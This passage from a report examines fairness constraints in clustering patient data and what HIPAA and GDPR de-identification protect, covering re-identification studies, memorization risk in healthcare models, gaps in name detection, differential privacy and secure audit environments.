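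*Fair Clustering with Clusterlets* (Setzu and Guidotti, 2025) reverses the order of the fairlet method. Its method first clusters each group separately into compact "clusterlets" and then combines clusterlets from different groups. On 11 datasets, the resulting clusters matched the overall mix of groups more closely than those of FRAC, the only rival method in the comparison. For heart failure patients, the average deviation from the overall mix was 0.003, compared with 0.034 for FRAC. The clusters were slightly less compact on most datasets.

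Setzu and Guidotti balanced their clusters by outcome class rather than by demographic group. In the Pima dataset, for example, the class is whether a person has diabetes. A "fair" result therefore has the same share of people with diabetes in every cluster, which would make the clusters useless for finding out who is at risk. The experiments show that the algorithm can balance a label, but not that it treats groups of patients fairly.

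*Streaming k-Medoids for Fair and Scalable Patient Phenotyping under Memory Constraints* (2025) presents the only one of these methods designed for patient phenotyping. K-medoids is like k-means, but each centre is an actual patient, so it can handle a mixture of numbers and categories. It normally compares every patient with every other, or 20 billion comparisons for 200,000 patients. The streaming version works through the data in chunks, matches the centres it finds in each chunk, and refines them on a small summary of the data. It was as accurate as the full method and used less than 10 GB of memory.

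In this work, "fair" means almost the opposite of balanced. According to the abstract, the method recovered phenotypes dominated by ethnic minorities when the researchers gave ethnicity enough weight in the distance between patients, and such clusters would have a low balance. The abstract reports no measure of fairness, such as a comparison of errors between ethnic groups.

The 200,000 asthma patients were also synthetic, built from findings in the medical literature. A high weight on ethnicity increases the distance between patients of different ethnicities even if their asthma is the same, so with real patients the method could create an ethnic "phenotype" as well as detect an existing one.

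### When equal shares hide a disease

The main medical objection to balance is that some conditions really do differ by sex, age or ancestry. *Machine learning-derived asthma phenotypes*, a study of 1,895 Swedish adults with asthma, found four types, including a "female-dominated early adult-onset asthma" with 545 members. Suppose 80% of them were women and the whole sample was half female. To balance this cluster without changing its size, an algorithm would have to replace about 164 women with men who have other kinds of asthma. The cluster's average patient would then be less typical of the subtype, and doctors might not notice the subtype.

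The subtype in the Swedish example may not be biological. The 47 variables included demographics, which may have helped form the cluster, and women may also be more likely to get a diagnosis at that age. An analyst can investigate these explanations only if the pattern is visible, and requiring equal shares would hide it whether its cause was biology or unequal care.

Forced balance can also create false outliers. In the earlier eight-patient example, the two patients furthest from their cluster centre after the fairlet method are both from group B. Their score of 10 is the most common in the data, so they look unusual only because the algorithm put them in the wrong cluster. Dickerson and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to flag one group disproportionately, and suggest using ordinary clustering for outlier detection.

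Supporters of constraints can reply that they work better for allocating services than for describing disease. If a city chooses clinic sites by clustering home addresses, the distance to a cluster's centre is how far someone must travel, and socially fair k-means protects the group with the longest journeys. Simoes and colleagues consider equal shares appropriate when decisions depend only on cluster membership. *Pediatric asthma population risk stratification using k-means clustering* (2025) comes closer to that situation. It used insurance claims and neighbourhood data to cluster 22,169 children on Medicaid in Arkansas, to help target outreach. If a health system offered help to one cluster, a group's share of that cluster would determine its share of the help.

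This reply is convincing for clinic sites but only partly convincing for outreach, because equal shares are fair only if the groups have equal needs. A hospital can avoid the conflict by using one clustering to study the disease and a different one, or none, to allocate the service.

### Repairing the data or changing the decision

The hospital that planned nurse calls for its "high-need" cluster shows how constraints compare with other remedies.

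| Remedy | High-need patients reached, group A | High-need patients reached, group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| Equal shares of each group in the cluster | 80% | 55% |
| Clustering without the utilization columns | 76% | 64% |
| Also calling everyone with three or more recorded conditions | 100% | 100% |

These figures are invented, and the order could differ in a real hospital, but equal shares never address why the cluster missed people.

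Repairing the data deals with the cause, if the analyst knows what it is. Besides removing utilization columns, a hospital can add patients' own reports of their illnesses or model how access affects the records. Some computer scientists instead add synthetic records so that an ordinary algorithm produces balanced clusters, a method Setzu and Guidotti describe. This changes the mix of groups but doesn't recover missed diagnoses.

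Changing the decision is often simplest. In the example, the hospital would make 88 extra calls and could leave its clusters as they are. But it would have to measure need, and the rule would still miss patients whose records show fewer conditions than they have. Only better data would help those patients. If the hospital can measure need well, it may not need the cluster to choose whom to call.

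No published study appears to show that a fairness constraint on clustering has improved patients' outcomes. The experiments described here measured balance, distances and computing time, mostly on public datasets that researchers chose for convenience. A health system could test the effect by randomly assigning clinics to use ordinary or constrained clusters for outreach, then comparing emergency admissions among high-need patients in the two groups.

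## What de-identification protects and what it leaves exposed

Most of the audits and corrections described so far need details about each patient, such as race, address and dates of care. Hospitals and insurers often remove some of those details before they share records. De-identification means removing or altering data so that a record is hard to link to a named person, and re-identification means linking it back to someone. Even when de-identification works, the records still contain the effects of unequal access to care, and the details an auditor needs to detect those effects may be gone.

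### The two routes under HIPAA

The main US privacy rule for health data comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule no longer limits sharing once data meet its de-identification standard. Hospitals and insurers can meet that standard in two ways, set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

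The simpler way is Safe Harbor. The organization removes 18 kinds of identifier, for the patient and also for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
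- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The organization must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

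The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with statistical expertise assesses whether the expected recipients could identify a patient from the data alone or by combining them with other reasonably available information. If the expert finds the risk is "very small" and documents the analysis, the organization can share details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as exact dates. The regulation gives no figure for "very small", so two experts can set different limits.

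Both routes leave some risk of identification even when an organization follows them properly, according to HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), which JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance* summarises.

As of July 2026, this part of the regulation was last amended in 2013. HHS published a wider revision of the privacy rule in November 2026, which takes effect on January 19, 2027. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, lists the revision's aims as better coordination of care, easier access for patients and fewer regulatory burdens, and does not include de-identification among them.

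### One record before and after Safe Harbor

The hypothetical asthma patient from the start of the report can illustrate Safe Harbor, with some invented personal details.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Keller | removed |
| Medical record number | 4471902 | removed |
| Date of birth | March 12, 1968 | 1968 |
| Address | 18 Elm Street, Philadelphia, 19104 | Pennsylvania, 191 |
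| Sex and race | Female, Black | Female, Black |
| Visits for asthma | January 14 and April 20, 2026 | two in 2026 |
| Eosinophil count | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Immunoglobulin E | blank | blank |
| Emergency visits for asthma | 0 | 0 |

De-identified data can still include sex, ethnicity and any age under 90, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. De-identification also does not correct a patient's record, which may have a blank where nobody ordered a test or a misleading zero for an emergency visit at another hospital. An algorithm that grouped her with healthier patients before de-identification would probably still do so afterwards.

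The record no longer shows the three months between her visits. That matters for methods that correct for unequal access, such as the heart failure model by Chiang and colleagues, which uses the time between visits to estimate how ill patients were when they first came for care. MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database, keeps these intervals by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random amount.

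Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify. A note might mention that a patient was the only woman to have run the city's fire department. That is a unique characteristic that could identify her, but a program that searches for names and numbers could easily miss it.

### The stricter European idea of anonymous data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) stops applying only when data are anonymous, meaning they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. It has no list of fields to delete to achieve this. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, explains how to test whether data are anonymous.

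Identifying someone, in this sense, doesn't require a name. It is enough to distinguish a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB proposes three criteria:

| Criterion | When data meet it |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No person has a unique combination of values |
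| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record to other data about the same person |
| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that depends on that person's own record |

Data that meet all three are anonymous. If data fail one, the organization has to look further before deciding whether they are anonymous. Keller's record probably fails the first, because few other women born in 1968 with ZIP codes starting with 191 would have her exact test results and number of visits. The record could satisfy Safe Harbor and still count as personal data in Europe.

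The European test also depends on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's top court held that the same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. Records that a hospital sends to an independent research institute could therefore be anonymous for the institute but remain personal data for the hospital. If the hospital instead hires a company to cluster its records, they are personal data for the company too, because the EDPB judges them from the hospital's perspective.

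This approach is still in dispute. According to Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, the European Commission put its reading of the judgment into a proposed law, and the Council of the EU rejected that reading in February 2026. The guidelines are a draft that was open for comment until October 30, 2026. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, raises the problem that a relative's DNA can help identify someone in a dataset, even if the relative never receives the dataset. Safe Harbor's list does not mention genetic data by name.

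Organizations can also pay for getting the label wrong. Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data that it had described as anonymous, according to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

### What re-identification studies found

In 2016 Australia's health department published Medicare and pharmaceutical claims for about 2.9 million people, a 10% sample of the population, after removing names and slightly altering dates. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) compared the records with publicly available information and reported unique matches for seven prominent Australians, including politicians and a footballer. The department had already withdrawn the data in 2016, after the same team showed it could recover doctors' identity numbers.

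A unique match can be the wrong person. The sample left out nine in ten Australians, so a record that matched a politician could belong to someone else of the same age with a similar history. For years, this uncertainty was a common defence of publishing samples.

In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) tested whether releasing data on only part of a population protects people from re-identification. They built a statistical model that estimates how likely a match in such data is to be correct. They concluded that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

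The figure is so high because a few dozen facts, taken together, can single out most people. With 33 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, about 96% of 340 million people would have a combination that nobody else has. Real facts overlap, so it takes more of them, but health records contain thousands of codes. Rare codes also narrow the search faster, since a diagnosis that one person in 1,000 has narrows it about as much as ten of those yes-or-no facts.

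The estimate by Rocher and colleagues assumes someone knows all 15 attributes. It doesn't measure how many patients anyone could find in a real dataset. Safe Harbor also removes or blurs some of the attributes most useful for identifying people, such as the full date of birth.

Defenders of data sharing argue that the measured risk is low when organizations follow de-identification standards. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, only two of which involved data de-identified to an existing standard. Of those two, one used health data and re-identified about two in 15,000 records (0.013%). Many of the alarming cases are therefore better evidence of the risks of careless releases than of the risks of de-identification done well.

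That is a good reason not to treat every shared dataset as exposed, but it rests on very few tests, all of them old. The EDPB notes that most known techniques now run on ordinary computers, and it expects AI agents to further cut the time and cost, including the cost of collecting information from many public sources. It recommends that organizations reassess the risk from time to time, because data that are anonymous today may not stay that way. HIPAA's Safe Harbor list includes no such reassessment.

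### Language models and memorization

Language models can pick up clues that older software ignored. *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could match redacted clinical notes to the patients they described. It compared three de-identification tools on notes from Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical centre in New York. Even with the most effective tool, the model re-identified 9% of the notes. The researchers worked inside the institution, so an outsider with less information might re-identify fewer.

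Models trained on patient records create a different risk because they may repeat private data from their training. Researchers have shown that chatbots can do this with private text when given the right prompt. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) examines this risk in models trained on sequences of medical codes, including codes from legally de-identified records. It proposes tests for memorization in models that outsiders can use only by entering prompts.

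Memorization is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A model that predicts an eye examination after a diabetes code has probably learned that people with diabetes often have their eyes checked. A model that is given a few of a patient's codes and produces a rare diagnosis that only this patient had may be repeating the patient's record. One way to check is to retrain the model without that patient and see whether it still makes the prediction. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, which is one reason tests that need only prompts are useful.

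Some successful extractions do more harm than others. Someone who must already know most of a patient's history to extract one more code gains little, unless that code reveals something sensitive, such as HIV or an abortion. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* therefore assesses risk in context and concentrates on practical threats rather than on every code a model reproduces.

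### Why some patients are easier to find

The average risk of re-identification can hide large differences between patients. The smallest area that Safe Harbor allows has just over 20,000 people. If they are spread evenly over two sexes and 80 birth years, about 125 people share each combination of sex and birth year. Adding race reduces that to about 112 people for a racial group that makes up 90% of the area and to an average of about 1.25 for a group that makes up 1%. Roughly 29% of the smaller group's members would be the only person with their combination.

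Most three-digit ZIP areas are much larger than this. In an area of 400,000 people, the same small group would have about 25 people in each combination. But adding a diagnosis that one person in 100 has would again reduce the average to less than one person per combination.

European and US law treat this inequality differently. The EDPB allows protection to vary between people in a dataset, but the risk must be insignificant for each of them. If it is too high for a few patients with rare diseases, and the organization doesn't handle their records separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. Safe Harbor applies the same list to everyone. The list's last category and Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition can protect a patient with an extraordinary history, but only if someone notices the problem.

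A hospital can protect patients who are easy to re-identify by deleting their records, as many do for patients with rare diagnoses. Pattern discovery then excludes these patients, and it already tends to merge small groups into larger ones.

### Names that software misses

The software that removes names from notes is a second source of unequal protection. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine de-identification methods on 100 clinical note templates, filled with names that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade of popularity. Most methods had statistically significant performance gaps along most of these dimensions. Names with another meaning also caused errors. Additional training on clinical text with more diverse names reduced the gaps.

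Small differences in detection rates between groups matter because notes repeat names. Suppose a program catches 99% of the names in one group and 95% in another, and each patient's name appears 20 times. If the errors are independent, the program will miss at least one mention for 18% of patients in the first group and 64% in the second. Patients with long hospital stays have more notes, so their names have more chances to be exposed.

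These results describe software from several years ago. Newer tools may have smaller gaps, but a tool that performs well in one place may not do so elsewhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Hospitals often can't use the strongest language models for this work because those models run on outside servers, and data agreements forbid sending notes there. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) considers fairness along with efficiency and how well methods transfer to new data.

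The tests may also be too lenient. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions written for one institution found identifiers that both the de-identification systems and the reference labels had missed. If the annotators missed an unfamiliar name, a program that also misses it is not penalized for it. An audit for unequal protection should therefore insert known names into the notes, as Xiao and colleagues did.

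Some hospitals replace the names they find with realistic invented ones, so that a reader can't tell whether any remaining name is real. This works less well for a patient whose name looks unlike the replacements. If nearly all the invented names are English, a missed Vietnamese name will stand out.

### Harm without naming anyone

De-identification protects people from being linked to their records. But much of the harm in this field comes from applying patterns found in the data to people, which doesn't require identifying anyone in the data and can affect people whose records were never in it.

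The EDPB gives an example from banking. A bank studies anonymous records of past loans and finds that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. It then uses this finding to conclude that a new applicant is a high risk. The dataset can still be anonymous, because the bank did not learn this from a record about the applicant. The conclusion is personal data, so the GDPR covers it, but the rules on anonymity did not stop the bank from finding the pattern.

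The same could happen with the disability insurer described earlier. Even if it had formed its "irregular" cluster from perfectly anonymous records, new applicants with irregular histories would still pay more, partly because of the cluster's ethnic mix.

Biases in care survive de-identification for the same reason. The atrial fibrillation phenotypes that depended partly on hospital use, for example, came from the de-identified MIMIC-IV records. Removing a race column also leaves in place the information about race that is spread over the other columns.

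A published finding can also harm a group's reputation. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) describes a dispute over blood samples that members of an Arizona tribe gave for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The tribe objected largely to what others had done with information about the group, and hiding individual names could not have resolved that complaint.

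It is a mistake to treat a dataset's privacy approval as evidence that patterns from it are safe to use. Some supporters of strong privacy rules might reply that de-identification was never meant to prevent discrimination and that other laws deal with it, which is a fair description of the law.

### When privacy blocks an audit

In the earlier example of a hospital's "high-need" cluster, an auditor without group membership data would see that the cluster included 192 of 280 high-need patients (69%), but not that it included 80% of those in group A and 40% of those in group B.

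Safe Harbor doesn't require the hospital to delete race, so this loss is often avoidable. But it requires removing surnames and full addresses, which auditors use to estimate race when hospitals haven't recorded it. A hospital could estimate each patient's race before removing the names and addresses, then attach the estimated probabilities to the record. It should round them first, because an exact figure such as 73.27% might reveal a particular surname and neighbourhood.

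Removing detailed location also hides differences that have nothing to do with race. An auditor who has only the first three digits of a ZIP code can't check whether a care programme misses people who live far from a clinic or in a poor neighbourhood within a rich city. Grouping everyone aged 90 or over together makes it impossible to compare people aged 91 and 99.

Privacy also benefits the groups an audit is meant to protect. If patients such as undocumented immigrants think a hospital will share their details, more of them may stay away or refuse to answer questions about race, which would make the records less complete. Auditors therefore have a practical reason to want strong privacy protection too.

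### Hiding small numbers

Organizations that publish tables often hide small counts, a practice called cell suppression. Medicare's rules, for example, bar researchers from publishing counts of 1 to 10.

In the audit of the "high-need" cluster, four members from group B had fewer than three chronic conditions. An analyst who followed the Medicare rule would have to hide the four. But the table also lists 36 members from group B, of whom 32 had high need, so a reader could recover the four by subtraction. The analyst would therefore have to hide the 36 or the 32 as well. Hiding the 36 would remove group B's selection rate of 18%, while hiding the 32 would remove the more important finding that the cluster included only 40% of group B's high-need patients.

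In a similar example from the EDPB, one report lists a company's total pay for its engineers as €550,000, and another shows that it has six engineers, five of whom earn a combined €480,000. A reader with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

Suppressing small counts affects small groups most. In a table of 70 clusters by race, a group with 200 patients would average fewer than three per cluster, so most of its row would be blank. A common response is to merge small groups into "Other", but this can hide that one of them gets much less care than the rest.

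### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach: it adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about whether any one person was in the data. An algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set of results S,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. If ε is 1, the factor is at most about 2.72.

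The comparison resembles a test the EDPB recommends for whether an inference depends on someone's record, which is to remove the record and see whether the inference still works. It also explains why differential privacy can't stop group harm. If the bank would have found the same pattern without a given person, the formula allows it to publish the pattern and use it against that person.

Before publishing a count, an analyst can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, whatever the size of the count. Suppose everyone already knows that group A has 200 high-need patients and group B has 80, and the hospital publishes only how many of these patients are in the "high-need" cluster.

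| | True value | Typical noise, ε = 1 | Typical noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share included, group A | 80% | 0.7 points | 7 points |
| Share included, group B | 40% | 1.8 points | 18 points |
| Gap | 40 points | 1.9 points | 19 points |

The noise hardly matters at an ε of 1, but at 0.1 the published gap could easily be 20 points or 60. A hospital can end up with an ε of 0.1 because privacy losses add up. If it allows a total ε of 1 and divides it equally among ten breakdowns of the same patients, each gets 0.1. An audit that checks many groups therefore uses up the allowance quickly.

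The definition also limits how reliably any algorithm can find rare patterns. Removing m people from the data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(mε). Suppose a rare subtype has five patients, ε is 0.1, and the algorithm reports the subtype by mistake 5% of the time when none of the five are in the data. When all five are in the data, it can report the subtype at most 0.05 × e^0.5 = 8.2% of the time, so a method that hides each person this well also nearly hides the group. With 30 patients, this calculation no longer sets a useful limit.

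In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict deaths in hospital and to classify chest X-rays, using a method that limited each patient's influence on the model and then added noise. This protected privacy but sharply reduced accuracy, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. Patients who differ from the majority tend to lose most under this method because it cuts their influence in particular.

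In *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States*, Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) calculated death rates using population counts from a trial version of the Census Bureau's privacy method. The noise added by the method changed the rates more for Black and Hispanic people than for White people, and more in thinly populated areas. The Bureau later revised the method, so the size of these errors doesn't apply to the final 2020 census. The same amount of noise distorts rates more for smaller groups because it is a larger share of their counts.

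Differential privacy does have one advantage over hidden cells for auditors. If an organization publishes the amount of noise it added, auditors can calculate a margin of error, which they can't do from a blank cell.

### Keeping privacy and auditing together

An auditor needs to compare groups, but rarely needs to publish individual records. Several arrangements make use of that.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can use | Main drawback |
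|---|---|---|
| Secure environment, with records that never leave it | Detailed records, including race and small groups | The data holder controls access, and results need checking |
| HIPAA limited data set | Race, dates, towns and full ZIP codes, but no names | Protection depends largely on a contract |
| Group totals from a statistics office | Totals for each cluster | Someone must already hold the missing information |
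| Tables with differential privacy | Results that anyone can see | Noise can hide small groups |
| Synthetic records | Artificial patients that resemble real ones | They can lose rare patterns or reveal real people |

A limited data set under HIPAA keeps much of the information that Safe Harbor removes, and HIPAA still treats it as protected. Organizations can share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and recipients must agree not to identify or contact patients. This agreement would not make the data anonymous in Europe, where the EDPB says that contracts can only add to technical protection.

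Secure access is usually the best choice for auditing small groups, and England's OpenSAFELY system shows that it can work on a national scale. Researchers write their analysis without seeing patients' records, the system runs it where the records already are, and staff check the results before release. *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) used the system to analyse the records of 17 million adults and found that Black and South Asian people had a higher risk of death than White people, even after adjustment for other factors. However, secure access cannot fill gaps in what doctors recorded, and about a quarter of the patients had no ethnicity on file.

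A hospital auditing its own cluster could do the same on a smaller scale. The auditor would calculate the 80% and 40% inside the secure environment and take out only those figures and their margins of error. HIPAA requires the hospital to give employees access only to the information their duties require, so the hospital should list race among the data an auditor needs.

Secure access has a serious weakness if the organization under audit decides who gets in. An insurer could cite privacy to refuse an auditor it expects to be critical. A regulator or an independent data centre could decide instead. In Europe, an auditor's independence can also affect the legal status of the data. Records that are anonymous for an independent institute would be personal data for an auditor hired to work on the hospital's behalf, and that auditor would have to follow the GDPR.

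A hospital can also act on what an audit finds in de-identified records. HIPAA lets an organization attach a code to each record, as long as the code is not derived from information about the patient and the organization doesn't reveal how to reverse it. An outside auditor could return the codes of the 48 high-need patients in group B whom the cluster missed. The hospital could then look up their names and have a nurse call them.
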